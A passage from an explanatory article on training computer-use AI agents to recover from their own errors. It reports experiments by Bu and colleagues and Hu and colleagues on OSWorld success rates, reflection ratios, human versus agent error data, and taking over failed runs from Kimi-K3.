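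Bu and colleagues report one of the few measurements of how recovery training affects consistency. They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 800,000 steps, a tenth of which showed an agent reflecting on a mistake or recovering from it. On OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, the larger model averaged a 47.4% success rate and passed all four runs on 33.8% of tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking averaged 41.0% and passed all four runs on 21.1%. The larger trained model's successes were therefore more repeatable, since it led by 6.4 points in average success rate but by 12.7 points in tasks passed on all four runs.

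Too much reflection can hurt performance. In smaller experiments, Bu and colleagues got the best results when 10% of the training steps involved reflection. At 30%, the agent did worse than with none. The fully trained agent also sometimes wasted steps on needless reflection. An agent that doubts too many correct steps has the same problem as a model that changes right answers to wrong ones when it reviews them.

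### Do trained repairs carry over?

Recovery training would be most valuable if it also helped with errors missing from the training examples. Bu and colleagues compared four training sets of 100,000 steps each. The second column shows average success after an error, and the last two show results on OSWorld.

| Training data | Success after an error | Average success | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
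| Human demonstrations without reflection | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Same, with a tenth replaced by people's reflections on their own mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Same, with a tenth replaced by agents' reflections on theirs | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Agents' runs only, including a tenth with reflection | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Examples based on human mistakes hardly helped agents recover from agent mistakes. People in the demonstrations mostly made mistakes carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place, whereas agents more often misread the situation or chose a wrong plan. This fits the reasoning behind DAgger, in which a learner trains on the situations its own actions lead to.

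The ability to recover seems to carry over between agents, at least shortly after a mistake. Hu and colleagues' trained model took over failed runs from the much stronger Kimi-K3. When it took over immediately after the mistake, it rescued 16.6% of them in at least one of three attempts, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. When the takeover came twenty steps later, Kimi-K3 rescued 23.1% and the trained model 15.2%. The training probably taught a general habit of looking back at recent steps, but tracing an old error through its consequences required a more capable model.

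Neither team tested its method on a kind of error that it had left out of training. The training and test tasks were separate, but both sets could contain the same kinds of mistake, such as reading a wrong quantity or using the wrong calendar. A stricter test would remove every example of wrong quantities from training and measure recovery from that error alone. Both methods also rely on a computer that the researchers can reset thousands of times. An agent can practice restoring a spreadsheet there, but it can't learn how an actual customer reacts to a correction or whether a supplier agrees to take goods back.
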